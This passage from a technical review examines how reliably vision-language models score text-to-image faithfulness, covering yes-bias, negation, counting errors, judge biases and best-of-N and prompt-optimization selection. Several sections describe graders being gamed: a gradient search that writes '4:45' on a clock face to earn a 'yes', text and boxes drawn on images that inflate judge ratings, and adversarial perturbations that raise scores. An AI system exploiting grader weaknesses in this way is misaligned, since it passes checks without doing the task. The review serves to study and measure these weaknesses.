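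In the example, (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 recovers the true 80%. But the correction works only while *u* stays the same, and a generator that learns to trigger mistaken "yes" answers raises *u*.

Ramos and colleagues ran the closest repetition with current models. Their questions were still lopsided, with "no" as the right answer to about 4% of those on ordinary captions. They also used NegBench, a test in which a score is used to pick the right one of four captions for a photograph. For its negated captions, such as "a kitchen with no people", the share was 87%.

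When Qwen3.5-27B answered the questions, DSG picked the right caption for only 10.7% of the photographs whose correct caption contained a negation, compared with 25% for random guessing. Soft-TIFA's rule, which averages the probability of "yes", picked it for 2.6%. VQAScore, which asks a single question that includes the "no", picked it for 84.4%.

Ramos and colleagues then kept the same questions and answering model but scored each question by agreement, as in Depict:

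$$a = p_{\text{image}}(\text{yes})\,p_{\text{caption}}(\text{yes}) + p_{\text{image}}(\text{no})\,p_{\text{caption}}(\text{no})$$

A correct "no" now scores as high as a correct "yes". Accuracy over all of NegBench rose from 19.1% to 88.3%, so the answering model had mostly been right, and the scoring rule had marked its correct answers as failures. A better answering model can't fix such a rule. The weakest of the eleven models tested got 26.2% with Soft-TIFA's rule, more than Qwen3.5-27B did.

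Negation is also a problem with generated images. On the GenAI-Bench prompts that involve it, the correlation with human ratings was 0.06 for Soft-TIFA, 0.26 for DSG and 0.53 for VQAScore. A generator trained to increase the share of "yes" answers could be rewarded for drawing what the prompt rules out.

### Near misses and newer answering models

Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025), in *CROC*, changed one property at a time, for example from "a white sheep" to "a blue sheep", and checked whether the matching image scored higher. Their hardest set covers eight categories, including counting, body parts, spatial relations and negation. They generated 56,000 images, and a person removed those that didn't show the intended property, leaving fewer than half.

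In choosing between two images for one prompt, CLIPScore was right at most 70% of the time on average, and VQAScore at least 85%. This is a much clearer win over CLIPScore than any in T2IScoreScore, but VQAScore is a single-question score. BVQA, an older decomposition score, was in the same group as CLIPScore and did worse than chance on spatial relations. With GPT-4o as the answering model, VQAScore was about 6 points more accurate than the best open alternative. Every open score failed at least 24% of the body-part tests.

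In *VisExMEM*, Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) gave DSG a much stronger answering model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DSG's pass rate on Winoground puzzles rose from 15.5% to 49.0%, but its result on Leiter and colleagues' hardest set fell from 77.7 to 72.1, barely above CLIPScore's 69.8 and well below VQAScore's 86.1. Negation may be part of the reason, and so may ties, since the test requires a strictly higher score for the matching pair.

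Current models also miss single errors when asked directly for a grade. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) generated images with Gemini 3 Pro Image and had the same model edit one error into each, such as a changed colour, a moved object or a misspelled sign. People checked that each edit deserved a lower grade. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 then graded the images before and after the edit. In some settings, the grade stayed the same for more than half of the edited images. The models did better when they saw both images side by side, but more reasoning did not consistently help. Sometimes a model described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the grade.

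These results don't carry over directly to TIFA or VQAScore. The models gave overall grades, which can stay the same even when a probability would change, and the study didn't ask them about each atom. Some of the edits, such as shadows falling the wrong way, don't concern faithfulness. But the study shows that when a 2026 model judges an image as a whole, it can miss a single added error, or detect it without changing the grade.

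Scores are especially likely to miss errors when the wrong image looks more typical than the right one. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) pairs a faithful but unusual image with a typical one that contradicts the prompt. Most standard scores ranked the faithful image higher far less often than people did. Graders designed to check meaning did better, but still fell short of people. For the prompt "a white cat chasing a black dog", a score with this bias might rate the more familiar image of a dog chasing a cat higher. Training a generator on that score would push it towards typical images, regardless of the prompt.

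### Changes nobody can see

A score should also stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, tested this on images that Stable Diffusion 3 had made from 1,000 COCO captions. They raised every pixel value by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, a change people cannot see.

| Score | Average change | Largest change |
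|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| CLIPScore | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| DSG | 3.09 | 50.00 |

VQAScore and DSG run from 0 to 100, so an invisible change could halve an image's DSG score. CLIPScore's average change was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the study's four generators, which was 0.63 with the same random seed, even though the change looks small. DSG probably swings more because it counts each answer as either yes or no. If the probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 49%, VQAScore drops by two points, while DSG removes all credit for that question and every question that depends on it.

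Such changes matter less when ranking generators than when comparing a few similar images of one prompt, where an invisible difference may decide which image scores highest. Zhang and Wan made the same small change to every image and did not search for changes that would raise the score. Such a search could find larger gains.

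## What the answering model fails to see

A faithfulness score can be wrong even when the questions are right and the method of combining the answers is sensible, because the answering model can misjudge the image. If the model says "yes" about something the image doesn't show, the image gets undeserved credit, which a generator can learn to exploit. Wrongly answering "no" about something that is there makes training discourage some correct images, but it doesn't give any incorrect image too high a score.

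Researchers have measured both kinds of mistake by testing vision-language models directly, mostly on photographs and edited pictures.

### Who is doing what to whom

Winoground tests sensitivity to word order with 400 puzzles. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, illustrates this with "the dog chasing the cat" and "the cat chasing the dog".

In 2022, every model that Winoground's creators tried performed near chance. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) describes a similar failure from 2023, in which the model BLIP chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence.

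Models that compare two vectors, as CLIP does, still do badly. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that the largest version of SigLIP 2, a newer model of this type, passed 13.3% of the puzzles, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. It found the right caption for both images in 38.8% of the puzzles, but the right image for both captions in only 17.0%. Guessing gets 25% on either task. Someone who generates several images and uses a score to keep the best one needs the score to identify the right image for a caption.

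Larger answering models do much better. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, got 69.8% with GPT-4.1, using answer probabilities as VQAScore does. They chose GPT-4.1 because probabilities weren't available for the newer GPT-5. Ramos and colleagues got 75.5% from VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B, while people pass 85.5%. Some of the remaining puzzles are hard for people too. According to *Winoground* (2022), people passed 92.9% of the puzzles with symbolic pictures, but only 41.2% of those that depend on how people use language in context.

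To pass a puzzle, a method must score each image higher with its own caption than with the other one, and each caption higher with its own image. Zhu and colleagues argue that this rule is too strict. They propose adding up the scores for the correct pairing and for the swapped pairing, and passing the model if the correct total is higher. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | "The dog chases the cat" | "The cat chases the dog" |
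|---|---|---|
| Picture of the dog chasing | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Picture of the cat chasing | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The correct pairing totals 1.65 and the swapped one 1.40, so the model passes. GPT-4.1 reached 91.4% under this rule, above the human figure. But the comparison is uneven because the human figure comes from the stricter rule, and guessing passes half the puzzles under this one.

The new rule may be a fairer measure of what a model can tell apart, but the stricter one is closer to how people use faithfulness scores. In practice, the scores are computed without the information that each image belongs to exactly one of two captions. In the table, someone who wants a picture of the cat chasing the dog would keep the wrong image, because it scores 0.80 and the right one scores 0.70.

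### Questions that guessing can't answer

NaturalBench tests whether a model uses the image. Each question comes with two photographs that require different answers, so a model that ignores the photographs and gives the same answer both times gets one wrong. One question asks whether an adult is chasing a child. A sample combines two questions with two photographs, and the model passes only if all four answers are right. Random guessing passes one yes/no sample in 16 on average, and always answering "yes" passes none.

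*NaturalBench* (2024) used CLIP and ChatGPT to help create 10,000 samples, which people then checked. People scored above 90%, and the best models of the time, including GPT-4o, trailed them by 50% to 70%. Most models tended to give the same answer whichever photograph they received.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with five open models, varying only whether the question came before or after the image in the input. The table shows the share of samples passed.

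| Model | Question after image | Question before image |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 35.5% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.6% | 23.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3% | 0.0% |

These are small models, and the largest commercial ones would probably do better. But faithfulness scores often use models of this size, since a training run may need millions of answers.

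When the question came before the image, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything. A model that does this would give every image full marks under DSG. When the question came after the image, the same model answered 87.1% of questions correctly on POPE, a simpler test of whether an object is in a picture. So the order of the inputs can determine whether a score works.

Abhinandan and colleagues traced the problem to the last step of the computation. Putting the question first helped the model represent the relevant parts of the image, but hundreds of pieces of image data then separated the question from the answer, and the model largely ignored the question when answering. Putting the question both before and after the image recovered most of the loss. On Winoground, repeating the image as well helped further, and the best result was up to 19 points above the better of the two results from putting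 the question only before or only after the image.

Yes-bias can be severe even without such a collapse. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* reports that LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to more than 90% of the questions on Winoground and two similar tests, although "yes" was correct for only about half. Even if the model answered all of those correctly, it must also have said "yes" to about 80% of the questions whose answer was "no". The wrong captions in Winoground differ from the right ones only in word order, so these mistakes involve near misses rather than gross mismatches.

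The researchers traced part of the bias to the model's attention to fixed text at the start of its input. When they redirected that attention to the question and the image, the model answered both questions correctly in more than twice as many Winoground question pairs. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, but it was the answering model in several of the studies that established how well TIFA, DSG and VQAScore work.

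### Objects that contradict common knowledge

A model can also answer from facts about the world that it learned in training. If it answers that a banana is yellow, the answer may come from the image or from the learned fact that bananas are yellow. Researchers distinguish the two by using pictures in which the learned fact is false.

*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model had to accept the statement that she is holding a sword and reject the statement that she is holding a torch. To rule out other explanations, a failure counted as reliance on prior knowledge only if the model knew what the statue normally holds, recognised it in the altered picture, and answered correctly when a text told it about the sword. All the tested models except GPT-4o still relied too heavily on what is usually true.

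Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, made smaller changes: they added a leg to 91 animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns. Five commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they counted correctly 17.05% of the time overall and 2.1% of the time for the animals' legs. About three quarters of their answers gave the number that would have been correct before the change.

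The same study included yes/no questions like those in DSG. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about a five-legged puma, all five models said "yes". The correct answer to such questions was "no" for all the altered pictures, but the models gave it only 25.1% of the time. In the formula for yes-bias, *t* is the share of "yes" answers when the thing is there and *u* is the share when it isn't, so here *t* is 100% and *u* is about 75%. A generator that drew the detail correctly half the time would then score 87.5% on it, and a perfect one 100%, so a 50-point difference in accuracy would shrink to 12.5 points in the score.

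People under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96% on these pictures, depending on the task, so some of the changes are hard to notice. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this difficulty by using 554 pairs of pictures with clearly visible parts, mostly in small numbers, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People who saw each picture for a few seconds gave the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

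Sixteen models, some released in 2026, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, was the most accurate on ordinary pictures at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B was the most accurate on altered pictures at 64.6%. When the models got an altered picture wrong, 77% of their answers were the usual number. If they were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been more spread out.

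Accuracy on the unaltered pictures is therefore weak evidence of whether a model counts. Most studies of agreement with human raters use similar pictures, for which the usual answer is often the right one.

Warning the models helped only slightly. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw, average accuracy rose to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. In the workshop version of *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asking models to double-check or to rely only on the image added about 2 points.

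Showing the model the relevant part of the picture has mixed effects. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary and altered pictures, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary ones to 46.7% on the altered ones. Adding crops and enlarged views helped the two commercial models, but on average it made little difference to several open models or lowered their accuracy. The questions stated the usual fact first, so the test is harsher than a typical faithfulness question. Even so, the extra view won't reliably correct the answer in a score that first locates each object, as VPEval does.

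In many of these cases, the model seems to have the information but not use it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the part of the model that processes images, and it got the number of legs right 95.3% of the time. Removing the background, which makes the subject less familiar, raised counting accuracy across their tests from 17.1% to 38.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the parts it was counting was 35% higher when it answered correctly than when it didn't.

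### When the usual answer earns credit

If an answering model always reports that a car has four wheels, the prompt determines whether its mistake is a false "yes" or a false "no". When the image shows a car with three wheels, the model wrongly answers "yes" if the prompt specified four and "no" if it specified three.

| Prompt asks for | Image shows | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
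| Four wheels | Four wheels | yes | yes |
| Four wheels | Six wheels | no | yes (false "yes") |
| Six wheels | Six wheels | yes | no (false "no") |
| Six wheels | Four wheels | no | no |

For either prompt, the right and the wrong picture get the same answer, so a generator's score doesn't change if it draws extra wheels on a four-wheeled car or leaves two off a six-wheeled one. The generator can therefore end up producing the wrong picture if that picture is easier to draw or does better on another question, although the score for this question alone doesn't favour it.

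Generators often have the same bias. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. An answering model biased toward four rings can correctly reject that picture, but it would probably also reject one with five, so training on its answers would do little to change the generator.

Missing parts are easier to exploit than extra ones. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a missing part and 22% to 36% of pictures with added parts. If a prompt asks for a table with four legs and the generator draws three, the answering model is fairly likely to count four.

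The answering model's failure to see a detail only matters when the prompt mentions that detail. The prompt "A black dog chasing a white cat" leads to no question about legs, so a dog with five legs would get full marks from TIFA or DSG even with a perfect answering model. VQAScore's single question doesn't mention legs either.

Models also tend to count less accurately when there are more objects. On the altered pictures in *CounterCount*, accuracy fell from 69% when the right number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a test of models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in which the best one counted three-dimensional blocks correctly 20.5% of the time. A miscount gives a false "yes" when the wrong count happens to match the prompt, and a false "no" when the image matches the prompt but the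 count doesn't.

### Position and negation

The evidence on spatial relations is thinner. *Frame Evidence* (2026) tested seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 288 multiple-choice questions about spatial layout across several images. The models answered 26% to 34% correctly. These figures don't apply to a single generated image, because combining several views is harder than telling whether a dog is to the left of a cat. They also don't separate false "yes" answers from false "no" answers.

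Between that study's two runs of the same questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed seven of its answers, but its total moved only from 83 correct to 84. A small change in an average can hide several changes in individual answers, and those determine which of several images someone keeps.

Much of the problem with negation comes from the scoring rules of DSG and Soft-TIFA, which treat a correct "no" as a failure. The answering model's sensitivity to wording, which *NegT2IBench* measured, adds to the problem.

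### Changes that raise a rating without adding anything

A model's judgment can also shift when something irrelevant to the prompt changes. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this in judges, which are vision-language models that directly rate how well an image matches its prompt.

The FRAME benchmark has 500 images from DALL-E 3, divided equally among people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. Some prompts were altered before the images were generated so that faithfulness would vary. For example, the original prompt might be for three flamingos drinking in a meadow, while DALL-E 3 received one for four flamingos in a tropical rainforest. People then rated how well each image matched the original prompt, giving an average of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5.

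Hwang and colleagues edited each image in several ways that leave its faithfulness unchanged:

- They increased the brightness or adjusted the mid-tones.
- They added a black border.
- They drew boxes around the main objects.
- They wrote on the image, using the words "Reference Image", one keyword from the prompt, or the whole instruction.
- They applied a beauty filter to pictures of people.

The shifts below, in rating points, come from averaging the published average ratings across scene types. Boxes have no result for outdoor scenes, so the boxes column covers the other four types.

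| Judge | Original rating | Brighter | Instruction written on image | Boxes drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.07 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.13 | +0.82 | +0.10 |

Writing the instruction on the image had the most consistent effect, raising every judge's average rating for every type of scene. It more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's ratings of animals and indoor scenes. Boxes had a large effect on GPT-4o, whose average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05, but they slightly lowered two other judges' ratings. The beauty filter had no consistent effect.

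The evidence for the smaller shifts is weaker. Hwang and colleagues counted a change as successful if it raised the average rating at all, and 64.7% of the combinations of scene and change met this standard with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But even an unbiased judge would show a rise in about half the combinations, because its ratings vary a little.

The biases also appeared when judges compared two images. Hwang and colleagues generated a second set of images from the same instructions and asked GPT-4.1-mini which image in each pair matched the instructions better, showing every pair in both orders. For four of the five types of scene, the first set did no better than the second before the editing but did better afterwards.

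Hwang and colleagues told the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to disregard superficial changes that don't affect how well the image matches the instruction, but this barely helped. Writing the instruction on the image still raised ratings by 5.3%, down from 5.8%, and a black border still raised them by 10.1%, down from 10.4%. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of the border to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered ratings by 1.0%, now raised them by 4.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the boxes draw the model's attention to the objects while it reasons.

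These judges gave a single rating, so the sizes of the shifts don't apply to TIFA, DSG or VQAScore. Text in the image could plausibly affect those scores too, since PaLI answered "yes" to almost any question about text if the image contained any.

A generator also has to produce a change by chance before training can reward it, as with the planted triggers in Gupta and Joshi's review. Few generators draw labelled boxes or print their own prompts unasked, so training may never reward those changes. Brightness, however, already varies between images, so training could easily pick up its effect on the ratings. That effect is small, but a small reward that is always available can still shape what the generator learns.

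Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that deliberately perturbing an image can raise its scores on TIFA, DSG and VQAScore.

### Judges that see correctly and decide wrongly

Two studies from 2026 looked at models that judge written answers about images. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) changed the question, the image or the answer in more than 1,800 samples and tested 26 models for nine types of bias. They measured whether a verdict changed when it should, for example because the evidence was missing or didn't fit, and whether it stayed the same when the change was irrelevant. Many models failed in both respects, systematically neglecting the image or the text and shifting their verdicts after changes that didn't affect the meaning.

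*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, ICML 2026) separates two causes of such errors. Sometimes the judging model misperceives the image. In other cases it perceives the image correctly but accepts an answer that contradicts it, because the answer is fluent and well argued.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors from misperceiving the image | Errors from following the answer |
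|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Park and colleagues' judge | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Following the answer was the more common cause of errors for all three judges. The researchers trained their own judge to rank sets of three answers, in which one was correct, one had a visual mistake but sound reasoning, and one had mistakes in both. This training nearly halved the errors from following the answer compared with Flex-Judge, the model they started from.

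In a faithfulness score, the answering model may accept the claim suggested by a question such as "Is the dog chasing the cat?", just as the judges accepted a fluent answer. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study also didn't use everything they perceived, since they sometimes described an error in an image but left its grade unchanged. If the answering model does the same, perceiving the image more accurately would correct only some of its false "yes" answers. Park and colleagues didn't test this on generated images, and the effect could be weaker there because a short question is less persuasive than a well-argued answer.

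## Choosing images and rewriting prompts by score

People can use a faithfulness score to get better images without retraining the generator. The simplest method is best-of-N selection, which generates N images for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Other methods search for a better starting point for the generator or rewrite the prompt until its images score well. These methods differ in how strongly they favour images the grader overrates.

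### How much pressure each method puts on the score

The selection pressure in best-of-N has a known limit. An image that the generator draws with probability *p* is chosen with probability at most *Np*. If one image in 10,000 fools the grader completely, choosing among nine candidates returns such an image for fewer than one prompt in 1,000. Best-of-N is therefore a clean experiment, since researchers know exactly how much selection they applied. But this limit also means it can't show which errors would emerge during long training. Each training update makes high-scoring images more common, so an error that was once too rare to matter can become frequent.

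Searching over the starting noise can raise the score further. Most current generators begin with random noise and turn it into an image step by step. If the steps involve no chance, a given noise pattern always produces the same image, so one can find a high-scoring image by searching for the noise that produces it. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compared several ways to do this. Random search draws N noise patterns and is the same as best-of-N. Zero-order search starts from one pattern, tries N slight variations, moves to the one with the best score and repeats. Search over paths adds fresh noise partway through generation and continues from the best intermediate results.

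In early tests on pictures of single objects, Ma and colleagues used image classifiers as graders, and random search made the chosen pictures much less varied. They called this problem "verifier hacking" and hoped that searching in small steps from one starting pattern would reduce it. But each round of that search starts from the previous round's winner, so the limit of *Np* no longer holds for the search as a whole.

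The strongest way to optimize for the score is to use gradients. A vision-language grader is a neural network, so software can calculate how small changes to an image would affect the score and adjust the image to raise it during generation. This can produce an image that the generator would almost never make on its own. Rewriting the prompt can also make rare images common, because the generator is then responding to different words.

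### Choosing among nine images

The best evidence that moderate selection helps comes from *GenAI-Bench*, which used DALL-E 3 and SDXL to generate nine images each for 800 of its prompts. Three people rated the faithfulness of all 14,400 images from 1 to 5. The paper then used various scores to choose the best of three or nine images. A randomly chosen image had an average rating of 4.03 for DALL-E 3 and 3.30 for SDXL, and the table shows how much each selection method added.

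| Image chosen by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SDXL, best of 3 | SDXL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.13 | +0.26 |
| DSG | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| PickScore | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| ImageReward | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| CLIPScore | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| The human ratings themselves | +0.36 | +0.58 | +0.36 | +0.65 |

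VQAScore had no access to the ratings, so its gains are real improvements in the images people saw. Choosing among nine SDXL images closed about a third of the gap to a single DALL-E 3 image. With DALL-E 3, most of the gain came from prompts that involve counting, comparison or logic, where the average rating rose by 0.28. On simpler prompts, the average rose by only 0.11, from an already high 4.51.

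Choosing images by VQAScore achieved slightly less than 40% of the gain from choosing by human ratings, with both three and nine candidates. The true share is probably higher, because the last row of the table overstates the gain from human ratings. Choosing the highest-rated image favours images that the raters happened to overrate, and this overrating counts as gain because the same ratings are used to measure it.

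*GenAI-Bench* describes VQAScore as two to three times as effective as the other scores. That is true for DALL-E 3, but with nine SDXL images VQAScore's gain was only about 1.5 times PickScore's.

The table also shows that some scores stop helping as the number of candidates grows. Choosing from more candidates raises the average score of the chosen image, whichever score is used. Yet with DALL-E 3, going from three candidates to nine didn't improve the human ratings for PickScore or ImageReward, and the rating for CLIPScore fell from 4.05 to 4.01. That drop may be chance, but the higher CLIPScores clearly didn't bring better images. Choosing by VQAScore was still improving the ratings at nine candidates, the most the experiment tested.

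*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a clear decline in true reward in robot control. On one task, raising N, the number of candidate actions, from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The researchers had added noise to the grader and chose this task because it showed the effect strongly, so the result shows that such a decline can happen but not that it is typical.

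### Why the grader that chose the image can't measure the gain

Suppose a grader passes half of all images at random. Generating four images and keeping one that passes raises the pass rate from 50% to 94%, since all four fail only one time in 16, but it doesn't make the chosen images any more faithful.

When images are chosen by score, even a useful grader exaggerates the gain. Suppose 40% of a generator's images are faithful, and a grader passes 90% of the faithful images and 30% of the unfaithful ones. Someone generates several images and keeps a random one that passes, or any image if none pass. A second grader then checks the chosen images. It has the same error rates as the first, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's.

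| | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the grader that chose | 54% | 96% | 100% |
| Passed by the second grader | 54% | 68% | 70% |
| **Actually faithful** | **40%** | **64%** | **67%** |

With four candidates, the first grader's pass rate rises by 42 points, while the true gain is 24. Selection has helped a lot here, but the first grader's pass rate can't establish that, because it would also have risen if the grader's answers had been random. The second grader's pass rate rises only if the images are more faithful.

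A second grader that made all the same mistakes as the first would also give 96%. Real graders share some of their mistakes, so a second vision-language model is a weaker check than human ratings.

### Larger searches

Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, selected from as many as 256 images per prompt. They used Skywork-VL Reward, a vision-language grader, to choose among images from FLUX.1-dev, and a different vision-language model to judge whether the chosen images met the criteria of the UniGenBench++ benchmark. The search kept several images per prompt because the benchmark needs four. The average share of criteria met was 61.8% without selection, 65.4% with 8 images, 70.9% with 64 and 73.8% with 256. This share never fell as the number of images increased, though the last doubling, from 128 to 256, added only one point.

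In another test, Sabour and colleagues chose images using a mixture of CLIPScore and three scores trained on human preferences, then evaluated them with GenEval, which uses an object detector and works very differently from those scores. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.75, so the gain wasn't limited to the scores used to choose the images. The score for prompts about position rose only from 0.18 to 0.26.

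They also tried steering by gradients and found a clear case of gaming. The prompt was "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", and the grader was asked whether the clock showed 4:45. The search wrote "4:45" on the clock face and got a high score, although the hands showed a different time. Adding conditions to the question to rule out such tricks worked when there were only a few, but with four or more the search tended to get stuck. Separate questions about the hour, minute and second hands worked better. This is an example, not a measured rate, but it shows a weakness of asking one question about the whole prompt, since written digits can get a "yes" to a general question about the time without answering one about where the minute hand points.

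Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-BoN*, measured how much the result depends on which scores are used to select and evaluate images. Their method generates many drafts using little compute, picks the best and finishes only that one at full quality. With up to 300 seconds per prompt, selection by ImageReward improved ImageReward by 270%. The corresponding figures were 40% for HPSv3, another score trained on human preferences, and 26% for VQAScore.

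The 270% gain is large partly because ImageReward started low, rising from 0.33 to about 1.22. It is fairer to compare the selection methods on the same score. Selecting images by HPSv3 raised ImageReward to about 0.65, and selecting them by VQAScore raised it to about 0.59. So roughly two thirds of ImageReward's gain appeared only when images were selected by ImageReward itself. Some of that may reflect real qualities that the other scores don't measure, but Rawal and colleagues also found that the images selected by ImageReward converged on a narrow style, whatever the prompt. The ImageReward score jumped with the first batch of candidates and then stayed flat, so searching longer didn't help.

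General-purpose vision-language models produced smaller but more consistent gains of 6% to 14% on all three scores. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found that such a model was particularly useful for choosing images for spatial prompts, and likewise warned that search can improve one measure at the expense of another.

Ties can limit how strongly a large search optimizes for the score. When Rawal and colleagues had a vision-language model grade each image from 1 to 10, two or more candidates tied for the highest grade on over 80% of prompts, and at least 20 did on about 30%. Choosing among tied candidates is random, and adding more hardly helps. Direct comparisons between the leading images broke many of these ties and led to better choices.

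The studies by Sabour and by Rawal relied on automatic graders to measure the gain. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, added human judgments and found that the choice of grader can change the conclusion. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made 16 images for each of 398 GenEval-style prompts. InternVL3.5-8B then picked one of the 16 by answering VQAScore's question. The study compared this image with a single image from a version of the same generator trained on GenEval's score.

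People judged the picker's chosen images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the trained generator's. When Bhatnagar repeated the test with newly drawn images, the gap was 6.5 points. In the first test, an object detector similar to the one used in training measured a gap about twice as large as the one in people's ratings. A vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed no gap because it accepted more of the picker's mistakes, so its scores alone would have made selection look as good as training. The picker and the judge come from different model families, but the picker's language model is also from the Qwen3 series.

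Bhatnagar also found that some kinds of prompts often yield no correct image to select. When a prompt asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight candidates for only 52% of prompts, so even a perfect grader could not have chosen a correct image for the rest.

### Rewriting the prompt

If none of the images is right, different wording may help. Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, introduced OPT2I, which automates the rewriting:

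1. The generator makes four images from the user's prompt, and DSG scores them.
2. A language model receives the prompt, its average score and the answers to DSG's questions. It writes five paraphrases that should fix whatever is missing.
3. The generator makes four images from each paraphrase. DSG scores them against the user's original prompt, so a paraphrase can't earn a better score by asking for less.
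4. The language model receives the five best prompts so far, with their scores, and writes five more.
5. The process stops at a perfect score or after 30 rounds, and returns the best prompt.

OPT2I raised the DSG score by up to 24.9 points on 185 difficult prompts and, with the same generator, by 11.1 points on ordinary photo captions from COCO. Most of the gain came from selecting the best-scoring prompt rather than from showing the language model earlier scores. When the model wrote 150 paraphrases without seeing any scores and the one with the highest DSG score was kept, the gains were 22.2 points on the difficult prompts and 10.5 on the COCO captions.

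Part of the gain is probably luck. The best of up to 150 prompts was chosen by its DSG score on four images, and the reported improvement was calculated from those same scores. Mañas and colleagues found that the best score rose more with one image per prompt than with four or ten, while the average over all the paraphrases hardly differed. They attributed this to scores varying more when there is only one image. It is also easier to find a prompt that suits one noise pattern than one that suits four, but a prompt fitted to one pattern may not work as well with new noise.

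A later method, from *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025), tries 160 prompts and avoids this problem by scoring the winner on ten new noise patterns not used in the search. The prompts still improved, and the results on DSG were comparable to OPT2I's. This removes the effect of lucky noise, but the method still uses DSG both to choose the prompt and to measure the gain, so gains that come from consistent errors in DSG will still count as improvement.

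Mañas and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, but they described two such mistakes. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", every optimized prompt reached a DSG score of 100% although the number of teacups was still wrong. In another example, which used a version of CLIPScore that checks each object in the prompt separately, the images improved for about six successful rewrites and then got worse, with some elements exaggerated, while the score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in language models, but Mañas and colleagues observed it by inspecting one series of images themselves.

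Standard measures of image quality barely changed under OPT2I, so the higher DSG scores didn't come from generally worse-looking pictures. But those measures don't take the prompt into account, so they couldn't have detected the missing or extra teacups.

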